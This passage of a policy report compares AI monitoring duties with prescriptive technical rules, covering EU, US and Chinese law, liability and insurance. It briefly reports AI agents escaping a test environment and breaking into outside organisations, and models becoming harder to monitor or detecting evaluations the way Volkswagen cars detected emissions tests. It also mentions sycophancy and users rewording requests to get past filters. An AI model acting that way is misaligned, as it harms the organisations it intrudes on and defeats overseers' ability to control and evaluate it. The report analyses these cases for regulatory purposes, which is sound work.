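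Commitment 9 also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell downstream companies and users where they can report incidents. Samwald and colleagues justify this by noting that information about an incident is often scattered and that some of it may be lost before the provider learns what happened.

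The threshold for a serious incident excludes many early warnings. If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had happened in the EU under these rules, OpenAI would not have had to report the account when closing it, because nobody had yet been harmed. After the shooting, it would have had ten days to report, but only if it knew or suspected that ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. Small losses can also fall below the threshold, however many people suffer them. If 50 customers each overpaid an invoice because of the decimal-comma error, probably none of them would have suffered "serious harm to property", and the code has no rule for adding up their losses.

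### Data that deployers can keep to themselves

Neither Article 55 nor the code requires deployers to share usage data with the provider. Under the Act, information mainly flows the other way, since Article 53 requires providers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models. Signatories can ask deployers to report problems, or require it by contract, but the code itself does not require deployers to report minor faults.

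Later parts of the Act will add some information from deployers. For high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the system's supplier will have to monitor how it performs. Deployers in the Act's narrower sense will have to watch for risks and tell the supplier about serious incidents. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A recruiter's information will go to the company that sells the screening software, but that company won't have to forward its usage data to the provider of the underlying model. The new rules therefore won't pool cases from different suppliers.

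### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, as 高 explains, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The procedural rules for evaluations and fines, which took effect on 10 August, are in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

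The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, but they are not full-time investigators. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

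On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers before the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the topics included "monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office therefore asked about downstream monitoring within weeks of gaining the power to do so, but the companies' answers are not public.

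The Commission also opened three channels for outsiders: a complaint tool for the public, a confidential one for whistleblowers and one for downstream providers. The last is described as a way to complain that a model's provider has failed to meet its duties, for example on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity, which makes it narrower than a fault-reporting system. An invoicing company could use it if it never received proper documentation, but probably not if a properly documented model misread decimal commas, because the provider would probably not have breached a duty.

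The first dispute is about incidents during testing. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. It is unclear how well incident reporting worked in the Hugging Face case. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

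Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some think it doesn't, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. But Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the code covers the whole life of a model. If the exemption applies, a provider could have a duty to monitor its customers' agents but not its own experimental ones.

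In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for the code because one of its example methods, monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, becomes less useful if models reveal less of that reasoning. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

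Four months is too short to judge the law. So far, the Commission has relied on asking questions. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The TD Bank case supports their objection, because the bank's reports could not reveal that most of its transactions went unmonitored.

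### California, New York and China

Rules elsewhere either concern rarer and more extreme harms than the EU code does or apply to one type of product or content:

| Law | Who must act | Subject | Deadline for reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
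| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Annually from July 2027 | Since January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | None | Since November 2025 |
| Article 14 of China's generative AI measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content and illegal use | No fixed number of days | Since August 2023 |

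California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes nearly all the problems that downstream monitoring could find, because their damage is spread over many small events. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to collect usage data.

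New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law more closely. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. This gets information to officials sooner, but the first report will often contain little about the cause. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Federal action could make these state laws less important. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a bill to create a permanent federal AI Safety Board. Mills reports that companies could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

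The rules for companion chatbots are closer to a duty to look for a widespread problem. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243 has a similar requirement, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how often they made these referrals. Operators must also measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods. The number of referrals, like the number of accounts a company bans, will be hard to interpret on its own. Both laws apply to whoever operates the companion, so a provider is responsible for its own app but not necessarily for one that a deployer builds on its model.

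China's rule covers more of the monitoring cycle than any of the American ones. When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training the model, and report it to the authorities. When a provider discovers that someone is using the service for something illegal, it must take steps such as warning the user, limiting functions or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the user's activity. The rule also applies to companies that offer services to the public through an API.

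China's law is one of the few that mention retraining as a response to what a provider finds in use. But its definition of illegal content includes material that threatens the state's authority or national unity, so the same procedure that removes instructions for fraud can remove political criticism and expose the person who wrote it. This is an example of the danger Stein and Dunlop describe, even though the company does the monitoring rather than the government.

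### A duty to look and a duty to report

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse as soon as reasonably possible after they actually learn of it. It does not require them to monitor their users or search for such material. A company that scans every uploaded image may therefore have to file thousands of reports that it might never have had to file if it hadn't searched.

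One reason for this arrangement is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches by the government. If a law forced companies to search private messages, courts might treat the companies as government agents and exclude what they found from criminal trials. Many large companies search voluntarily, which makes this outcome less likely. A law that ordered AI providers to search every conversation for crimes would run the same risk. A law that required providers to measure error rates in a sample of conversations, with identifying details removed, would raise fewer problems because providers would not be searching for evidence against users.

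Most of the AI rules combine a duty to look for problems and a duty to report them, to varying degrees. SB 53's incident rule is mainly a duty to report, while New York's companion law imposes a duty to look but not to report. Measure 3.5 is a duty to look, and Commitment 9 includes some of each. Article 14 of the Chinese measures applies only after a provider has discovered a problem, but Article 9 makes providers legally responsible for the content their services produce, which gives them a strong reason to screen it.

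A duty to report is easier to enforce when the harm becomes public, because a regulator can compare news reports with the reports it has received. When harms stay hidden, a duty to report achieves little unless providers also have a duty to look for them. Journalists are unlikely to notice an error that occurs in one in 20,000 conversations, and a provider that has never counted such errors has nothing to report. A duty to look is harder to enforce, because the regulator has to judge the quality of a search that found nothing. The regulator could plant known errors in the data and check whether the provider finds them, much as the mock misuse operations suggested earlier would test whether it detects fraud.

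### The EU's ban on general monitoring duties

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and other companies that carry or store information for their users. Article 8 forbids governments from giving these companies a general duty to monitor that information or actively look for signs of illegal activity. The ban protects privacy and free expression, and spares small companies the cost of checking everything.

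Two judgments on an earlier version of the ban show what monitoring a court can order. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice decided in *SABAM v Netlog* that a court could not order a social network to filter all its users' files for copyrighted works, indefinitely and at its own expense. In 2019, it allowed a court to order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one that the court had already found defamatory. Facebook could search for such posts automatically, without judging each one itself.

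Whether Article 8 protects AI providers depends on what they do. It applies to "intermediary services", which handle information that comes from users. A chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model, so it is hard to call the provider an intermediary for that answer. The case for protection is stronger for files that users upload, conversations that they publish through a shared link, and data that a cloud company stores for a deployer. Under the AI Act, the DSA's rules on intermediaries remain unchanged, and an AI system can form part of an intermediary service. EU courts have not yet decided how the two laws fit together for chatbots.

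Article 55 and Measure 3.5 probably do not conflict with the ban even where it applies. They require a provider to assess defined risks by appropriate means, which can include samples, surveys and complaints, rather than to check every conversation for anything illegal. The DSA itself requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. But a law that forced a provider to scan all its users' uploaded files for every kind of crime would probably be invalid. Even if the provider fell outside Article 8, such a law would still have to satisfy the EU's rules on privacy and fundamental rights.

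### When liability rewards not looking

People who suffer harm often have to prove that a company was negligent, which is much easier with evidence that it knew about the danger. For example, the parents of the 16-year-old who died by suicide allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the company did not intervene. If OpenAI had never scanned the messages, the boy would have been no safer, but his parents would have had one fewer argument.

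An invented example shows how the incentive depends on the legal rule. Suppose a fault has caused €10 million of harm by the time monitoring could reveal it, and will cause another €10 million if the provider does not monitor. A provider that monitors repairs the fault at once and prevents the second €10 million. But its records also contain earlier warnings that employees overlooked, which raise the victims' chance of winning compensation from 10% to 60%. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring and repair, the provider can expect to pay these amounts:

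| Legal rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Effect of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove that the provider knew of the fault | €2 million (10% of 20) | €6 million (60% of 10) | Costs €4 million |
| The provider is also liable if it should have known, which gives victims a 60% chance either way | €12 million (60% of 20) | €6 million (60% of 10) | Saves €6 million |
| Victims must prove knowledge but cannot use the monitoring records | €2 million (10% of 20) | €1 million (10% of 10) | Saves €1 million |

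Under the first rule, the provider is better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would halve the harm. The second rule reverses this incentive because ignorance no longer protects the provider. The third rule also encourages monitoring, but only slightly. Under it, the people already harmed can expect €1 million for €10 million of damage.

Courts often apply something like the second rule already. In negligence cases, a company may be liable for a danger that a reasonable company would have discovered. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, applies a similar idea to directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety. For AI, it is hard to establish what a reasonable provider would have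 found. As monitoring becomes more common and providers publish more about their methods, a provider that does none will be harder to defend.

Under strict liability, victims need not prove fault, so companies also gain no advantage from being unaware of problems. A new EU directive extends this kind of liability to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance through updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume that a product was defective if a company refuses. But victims still have to show damage that the directive covers, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of private property or data. It does not cover a business that sends wrong invoices or an applicant whom a model unfairly rejects.

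Even strict liability won't make a provider look for harms that no victim can trace to it. Someone who becomes more isolated after a year of talking to a flattering chatbot may never think of suing, and would struggle to prove that the chatbot was the cause. If only one victim in a hundred brings a successful claim, the provider bears about 1% of the damage. A regulatory duty to look for such harms is more promising than liability.

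### Protecting companies that look

Other industries have tried to make it legally safe to look for problems without excusing the harm itself. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots for the US aviation authority, which normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send safety analyses to specialised organisations without giving patients' lawyers a right to use them in court. The law does not protect the underlying facts, so the patient's original medical records remain available.

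A similar rule for AI could protect a provider's internal study of why its model misreads decimal commas, while leaving the conversations and the dates of any warnings available to victims. The protection could also end if the provider failed to repair a serious fault within a set time, so that a company couldn't gain protection by studying a problem it had no intention of fixing.

Texas has adopted a version of this idea in its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The Act gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through feedback, testing or an internal review and substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. It also gives them 60 days to correct a violation before the state can seek penalties. But the Act mainly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as designing AI to encourage self-harm, so the defence will rarely matter for accidental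 defects. The EU's code takes a smaller step by stating that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This does not stop a victim's lawyer who obtains a report from using the facts in it.

The DSA addresses a closely related problem. A platform is generally not liable for illegal content it stores if it doesn't know about the content, which could make searching risky. Under Article 7, companies don't lose this protection merely because they search voluntarily and in good faith. But once they find something illegal, they have to act.

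These protections would work better alongside a minimum duty to monitor. A regulator could require providers to analyse a random sample at set intervals, preserve the results and submit the method to an independent auditor. It could then penalise providers for missing or careless monitoring, but not for finding many faults. Reporting deadlines could also start when a provider should have recognised an incident. Under the EU code, they start only when the provider learns of its model's involvement, so a provider can postpone the deadline by delaying its investigation.

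### Insurers, customers and public scores

Insurance could reward monitoring before anyone sues. An insurer that covers a provider's mistakes could charge a lower premium if the provider keeps good records, much as insurers offer discounts for fire alarms. But insurers have little data on how much monitoring reduces losses. They also have particular reason to fear large-scale problems, because if one model makes the same error in 2,000 products, all 2,000 businesses may file claims at once, whereas house fires usually happen independently. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that use these clauses have no reason to check how well anyone monitors the excluded risk.

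Large customers can require monitoring in their contracts. A hospital group could require its supplier to report known faults within a week, give notice of model updates and share error rates. Governments can do the same on a larger scale. Under a White House memorandum of April 2025, US federal agencies must monitor the AI they use for decisions with serious consequences, which gives them a reason to demand information from suppliers. But customers also want confidentiality. The banks and other companies that objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule used their bargaining power to limit what Anthropic could keep. Procurement will therefore tend to produce monitoring that protects the buyer more than job applicants or end users, who take no part in the negotiation.

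Public transparency scores put pressure on a provider's reputation. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. A commercial company can therefore disclose a lot, although IBM mostly serves businesses and has different secrets to protect than a company with a mass-market chatbot. Companies still disclosed little about the use and impact of their models after release, just as they had disclosed little about policy enforcement in 2023.

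The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, so a ranking can change behaviour. But a transparency score rewards a company for describing its monitoring, whether or not the monitoring works. A provider competing for customers may find it easier to publish a good description than to search for embarrassing faults.

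An index could measure something closer to performance by scoring providers on results that outsiders can check: how many planted errors they found, how long they took to repair confirmed faults, and what share of deployers they told about those faults. A company that searched harder would then score better. However, providers alone have most of these figures, and they don't have to give them to the researchers who compile an index. A regulator with the AI Office's powers could demand them.

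## Monitoring duties compared with prescriptive technical rules

A law can set technical requirements for a provider's product instead of requiring the provider to look for harm. Legislators can, for example, require a hidden mark in every generated image or ban software that undresses people in photographs. Such rules can prevent some harms that monitoring would find too late, but they do little about faults that nobody foresaw.

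### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work that they affect. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls technology-based, names the equipment or steps that a company must use. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies to planning and requires the company to identify hazards, choose its own countermeasures and check whether they work.

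| Kind of rule | Example for the decimal-comma error | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Models that handle invoices must pass every number through a named checking program | Companies are alike and their technology changes slowly |
| Performance-based | A model may misread at most 1 in 100,000 decimal commas on an official test | The regulator can measure results cheaply |
| Management-based | The provider must look for number errors, repair those it finds and keep records | Companies differ and results are hard to measure |

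By these tests, foundation models usually call for management-based rules, because their uses vary widely, providers replace them within months, and regulators rarely see the results. But some problems are easier to measure. For example, anyone with the right software can check whether an image contains a mark, so a rule about marks is fairly easy to enforce.

Most monitoring duties are management-based, including the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves the methods to the provider. Legislators could instead write a prescriptive duty, such as storing every prompt for 30 days, or a performance-based one, such as finding 80% of planted errors. A safeguard that works before any harm occurs does not have to be prescriptive. For example, a law could let each provider design its own protection against biological weapons but forbid the model's release until a regulator has approved the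 design. Legislators can therefore decide separately whether companies must act before or after harm appears and who chooses the method.

### When a duty to look is enough

A company that is deciding whether to look for hazards doesn't yet know what it will find. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two steps. The company first compares the cost of searching, C, with the gain it expects from acting on the results, E(M). After the search it knows the actual gain, M, and acts voluntarily only if M is positive. What the law has to require depends on both steps:

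| Does searching pay? | Does acting on the result pay? | What the law must require | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, E(M) > C | Yes, M > 0 | Nothing | A fault that drives paying customers away |
| No | Yes | A search | A rare number error that is cheap to repair |
| Yes | No | A repair | A fault found in routine product research whose repair would make the model slower |
| No | No | Both | Flattery that users enjoy |

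A Massachusetts law requires large users of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, but doesn't require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging for faults that a model provider would normally want to fix once it knew of them, such as misreading a decimal comma, but less so for sycophancy, because a less flattering model may lose users.

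A duty to repair without a duty to search can leave the public worse off. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that a search will reveal something worth $1 million to it, an expected gain of $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the search will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it, the expected result becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, a loss of $100,000. The company then no longer searches, and the public loses both possible discoveries. A law that orders AI providers to repair every fault they find therefore also has to require them to search and to show the regulator how they searched.

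### Arguments for flexible rules

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI suits management-based regulation. A guardrail works because engineers know where the road runs, but people use general-purpose models in ways that no regulator could predict. They prefer a "leash", which lets the company explore but requires it to plan for possible harms, watch for new ones and remain able to intervene. The leash should be stronger where a system could do more damage or has caused trouble before.

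They accept specific rules for well-understood risks. A law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks it how to harm themselves. It could also require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brake. They see such rules as additions to a management duty, because a fixed list of responses would not reveal new dangers.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows how human oversight can fail. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's plan might have led to more testing at night. But the car already had a human overseer. Uber had also disabled the car's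 built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, so a simple rule requiring a working emergency brake might have helped even with an inattentive supervisor.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place regulatory requirements on a spectrum. At one end are principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", and at the other are rules that name a particular training method. Requirements within the same law can sit at different points. The researchers favour specific rules when experts understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it, and companies need legal certainty. They also prefer specific rules or close oversight when companies' interests differ from the public's.

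These considerations conflict for foundation models. Providers have too little incentive to prevent harm to others, which favours specific rules, but regulators often don't know which measures work. Schuett and colleagues would therefore start mostly with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts supervise closely, and build up the regulators' expertise quickly. The rules should probably become more specific as knowledge improves.

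They would already write quite specific rules about what companies report to governments, because the useful categories of information are fairly clear. They would keep rules about testing for dangerous abilities more abstract, because no best practice existed when they wrote. By the same reasoning, a monitoring law could specify what a provider reports, such as the number of conversations it sampled, the error rates and how long repairs took, while leaving the detection method open.

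Their proposal assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and they acknowledge that anyone who disagrees with their assumptions might prefer more rules. If a thinly staffed regulator such as the EU's AI Office can't assess what providers tell it, a flexible duty loses its main protection. But more rules would not necessarily solve the problem. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements that failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s.

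### Marking and detecting generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act does not prescribe a technique. A provider can attach information about a file's origin or add a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words.

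A regulator can check compliance by generating content and looking for the mark, without reading anyone's conversations. Marking's effect on harm is less certain. Attached information can disappear when someone takes a screenshot, and a fraudster can choose an open-weight model and remove its marking. Schuett and colleagues note that watermarks don't consistently survive tampering, but they still favour fairly specific requirements because other fields have standards that AI companies could adapt. A mark that survives still doesn't protect the victim of a sexual fake, because the picture can humiliate her even when everyone knows a machine made it.

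It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because the deadline for older systems passed only days ago. In 2025, before the rule applied, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Those results reflect what providers did voluntarily, so they do not show how providers respond to a law.

In 2023, Alistair Knott and colleagues proposed that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting a model's output before releasing the model to the public. California adopted a narrower version in 2024. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether their own system created or altered an image, video or sound recording, but the requirement doesn't cover text.

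AI-written text is hard to detect. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that recognised 26% of AI-written texts in its tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a school used it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would flag 26 of those and 81 that students wrote themselves, so about three in four accusations would be false. OpenAI withdrew the tool after six months because of its low accuracy. A watermark built into the text can work better, but rewriting the text weakens it. A strict detection requirement in 2023 would therefore have kept many language models off the market or forced companies to offer a harmful tool.

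For images and sound, such tools could also help with monitoring. If social networks could recognise the marks, they could count the pictures from each model that they removed for abuse and report the number to the provider.

### The EU ban on sexual fakes

The AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, since 2 December 2026. That was the deadline for companies to adapt their systems, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

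The ban is less prescriptive than it sounds. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks it by selling a system made to produce such images. A provider of a general system breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images without significant technical changes. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images, which is a performance standard, and "correct observed or reported misuse", which requires the provider to respond to what it learns after release.

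The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and handling complaints. A provider can choose among them, but the chosen safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Where a provider keeps control of its system, for instance through a website, the safeguards can include tracking misuse in line with privacy law. The words "observed or reported" leave some doubt about how hard a provider must look. A provider that ignored its own output might observe very little, though it would have to act on complaints.

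A precise ban also leaves gaps. This ban covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, but not pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are covered. It therefore probably would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made, although other laws might. A provider that monitored for complaints about degrading pictures could notice the problem whatever the subjects were wearing.

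The ban also shows how slowly legislation adapts. It began to apply about eleven months after the surge in Grok's pictures, even though legislators could add it to a bill that was already under way. X introduced its own first limit, which was also late, after eight days.

### Comparing the two approaches

The following comparison assumes a management-based monitoring duty, since that is the usual kind:

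| Criterion | Monitoring duty | Prescriptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must know | How to judge whether a search was good enough | Which measure works, and for whom |
| Speed of adaptation | Provider can change its methods within days | Someone has to amend a law or standard |
| Ease of proof | Hard, because "appropriate" is open to argument | Easier, because the measure is present or absent |
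| Cost to small firms | High: staff, data and records | Low if a ready-made tool exists, otherwise high |
| Gaming | Companies can search where they expect to find little | Companies can follow the wording and defeat the purpose |
| Privacy | Someone has to analyse how people use the model | Regulators can often check without users' data |
| Harm before detection | Some is unavoidable | None, if the measure works |

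Monitoring is a heavier burden for small firms partly because of their scale. A monitoring team that costs €2 million a year takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns €10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns €10 million. The smaller company also gets less information for the same money. If it has 1% of the larger company's traffic, it needs 100 times as long to collect the same number of cases of an equally common fault. A host that serves several small providers could reduce this disadvantage by monitoring on behalf of all of them.

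Volkswagen is the standard example of a company gaming a rule, and Schuett and colleagues cite it as an argument against specific rules. The company's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced their pollution only while it lasted. Researchers exposed the fraud after measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The same could happen with AI, since some models can detect when they are being tested. Monitoring models in ordinary use makes such cheating harder.

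The harm done before a repair can be estimated with a simple formula. Suppose analysts notice a problem after k recognised cases, people recognise a share s of all cases, the problem occurs r times a month, a repair takes T months, and each case does harm h. The total harm before the repair is then

(k/s + r × T) × h.

For the decimal-comma error, suppose k is 10, s is 5%, r is 1,000 a month, T is half a month and h is €20. The error occurs 200 times before anyone notices the pattern and another 500 times during the repair, for a total harm of €14,000. The number of cases before detection, k/s, doesn't depend on how common the problem is, though a common problem reaches that number sooner. Refunds can undo much of the harm.

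If an attack does €10 billion of damage, even perfect monitoring that recognised the first case afterwards would prevent none of that damage. A safeguard that stopped half of such attacks would save an average of €5 billion per attempt. It also needs no past cases, which matters for an event that may happen once in decades or never, but somebody has to think of the attack in advance. Monitoring therefore works best against unforeseen harms that are frequent and reversible, while prior safeguards work best against known harms that are irreversible.

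### Biased screening of job applicants

The most obvious prescriptive rule against racial bias forbids software from using an applicant's race. Coglianese and Crum explain that this fails because a model can discriminate through related information such as postcodes, and a developer that isn't allowed to use data on race can't easily check for this discrimination. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned from a history of mostly male applicants to favour men.

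Since July 2023, a more sophisticated rule in New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and race. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Even an exact formula is hard to enforce if outsiders can't tell who has to apply it. A formula can also measure the wrong thing. In the pymetrics case, combined figures hid racial gaps in individual positions.

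Monitoring can track outcomes by position, compare employers, and find disadvantages that no law lists, but it needs sensitive data. The AI Act's new Article 4a allows companies to process data such as applicants' race when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It doesn't require them to look for bias where no other rule does, and they may not pass the data to other parties. To find bias across many employers, each company would therefore have to calculate its own figures and share only totals, which would not show whether the same person had been rejected everywhere.

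Monitoring with a prescribed measurement suits this problem best. The law would specify how companies calculate selection rates and for which groups, and analysts could still look for other patterns. Late detection still helps because an employer can reconsider applicants whom its software wrongly rejected, though this doesn't restore the income they lost in the meantime.

### Sexualised images

The harm here is well known, and providers can prevent much of it with filters and other safeguards. It is also hard to reverse, because people copy a picture before anyone removes it. At the rate the *New York Times* estimated for Grok, each day's delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women. Legally requiring safeguards before release is clearly better than waiting for complaints.

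But users keep finding new wordings that get around filters, and no rule can list them all. A provider needs to sample its model's output and study complaints to find out which requests still get through. The EU was therefore right to combine prevention with correction in its ban. Providers of open-weight models have to make most of the effort before release, and the preamble allows for this because it calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the model.

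### A rare catastrophic misuse

Suppose a filter has a 95% chance of blocking each request for help with a biological weapon, independent of earlier attempts. Someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^10). If the provider also tracks attempts and closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95^3). Monitoring can therefore greatly strengthen a preventive safeguard, at least until the attacker opens another account. On its own, monitoring would record a dangerous answer only after the attacker had received it.

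Legislators could set a performance-based rule that forbids the release of a model with dangerous biological abilities until the provider has shown independent testers that its protection works. The law need not name a particular filter. Specialists are still working out which safeguards are effective, and a method that legislators chose today might soon be obsolete. The testers would have to use mock attacks, since nobody can calculate a detection rate from catastrophes that have not happened.

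### The objection that companies would regulate themselves

The best argument for prescriptive rules is that monitoring duties leave too much to the company being regulated. The provider decides what to look for and how hard to look, then writes the records that the regulator reads. Companies know their own hazards best, which is the main reason to give them flexibility, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that this knowledge also helps them hide those hazards.

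Their evidence from food safety supports the objection. In the 1990s, US regulators began requiring food companies to identify and control the points in production where contamination could occur. Three years after the rule took effect for fish processors, most still had plans that didn't comply. Inspectors visited them once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but many of those inspectors lacked the expertise to judge a plan, and officials in two large offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

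A prescriptive rule depends much less on a company's honesty than a monitoring duty does. Even a small regulator could generate 10,000 images with each provider's system and check them for marks automatically, but judging whether a provider had seriously looked for sycophancy would be much harder. A fixed rule also applies equally to all competitors, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to one that does less. Anthropic feared losing customers in this way when it began to require data storage.

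Defenders of management-based rules can reply that such rules have reduced harm despite weak enforcement. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan for hazards. They also call for audits, because companies might otherwise "go through the motions". Industry also influences prescriptive rules, since companies have much of the expertise and may dominate the bodies that write technical standards.

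The objection is most convincing when nobody outside the company can repeat its search. This is nearly the case for providers under the EU code. But replacing the code with fixed technical measures would give up the search for unforeseen faults. It would be better to keep the duty and add minimum requirements that inspectors can verify, such as random samples and planted errors.

### Rules that combine the two

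Some laws already prescribe how operators must respond to a problem but not how they must detect it. For example, the companion-chatbot laws in New York and California require operators to refer users at risk to crisis services, but let them choose how to recognise these users. Operators can therefore improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

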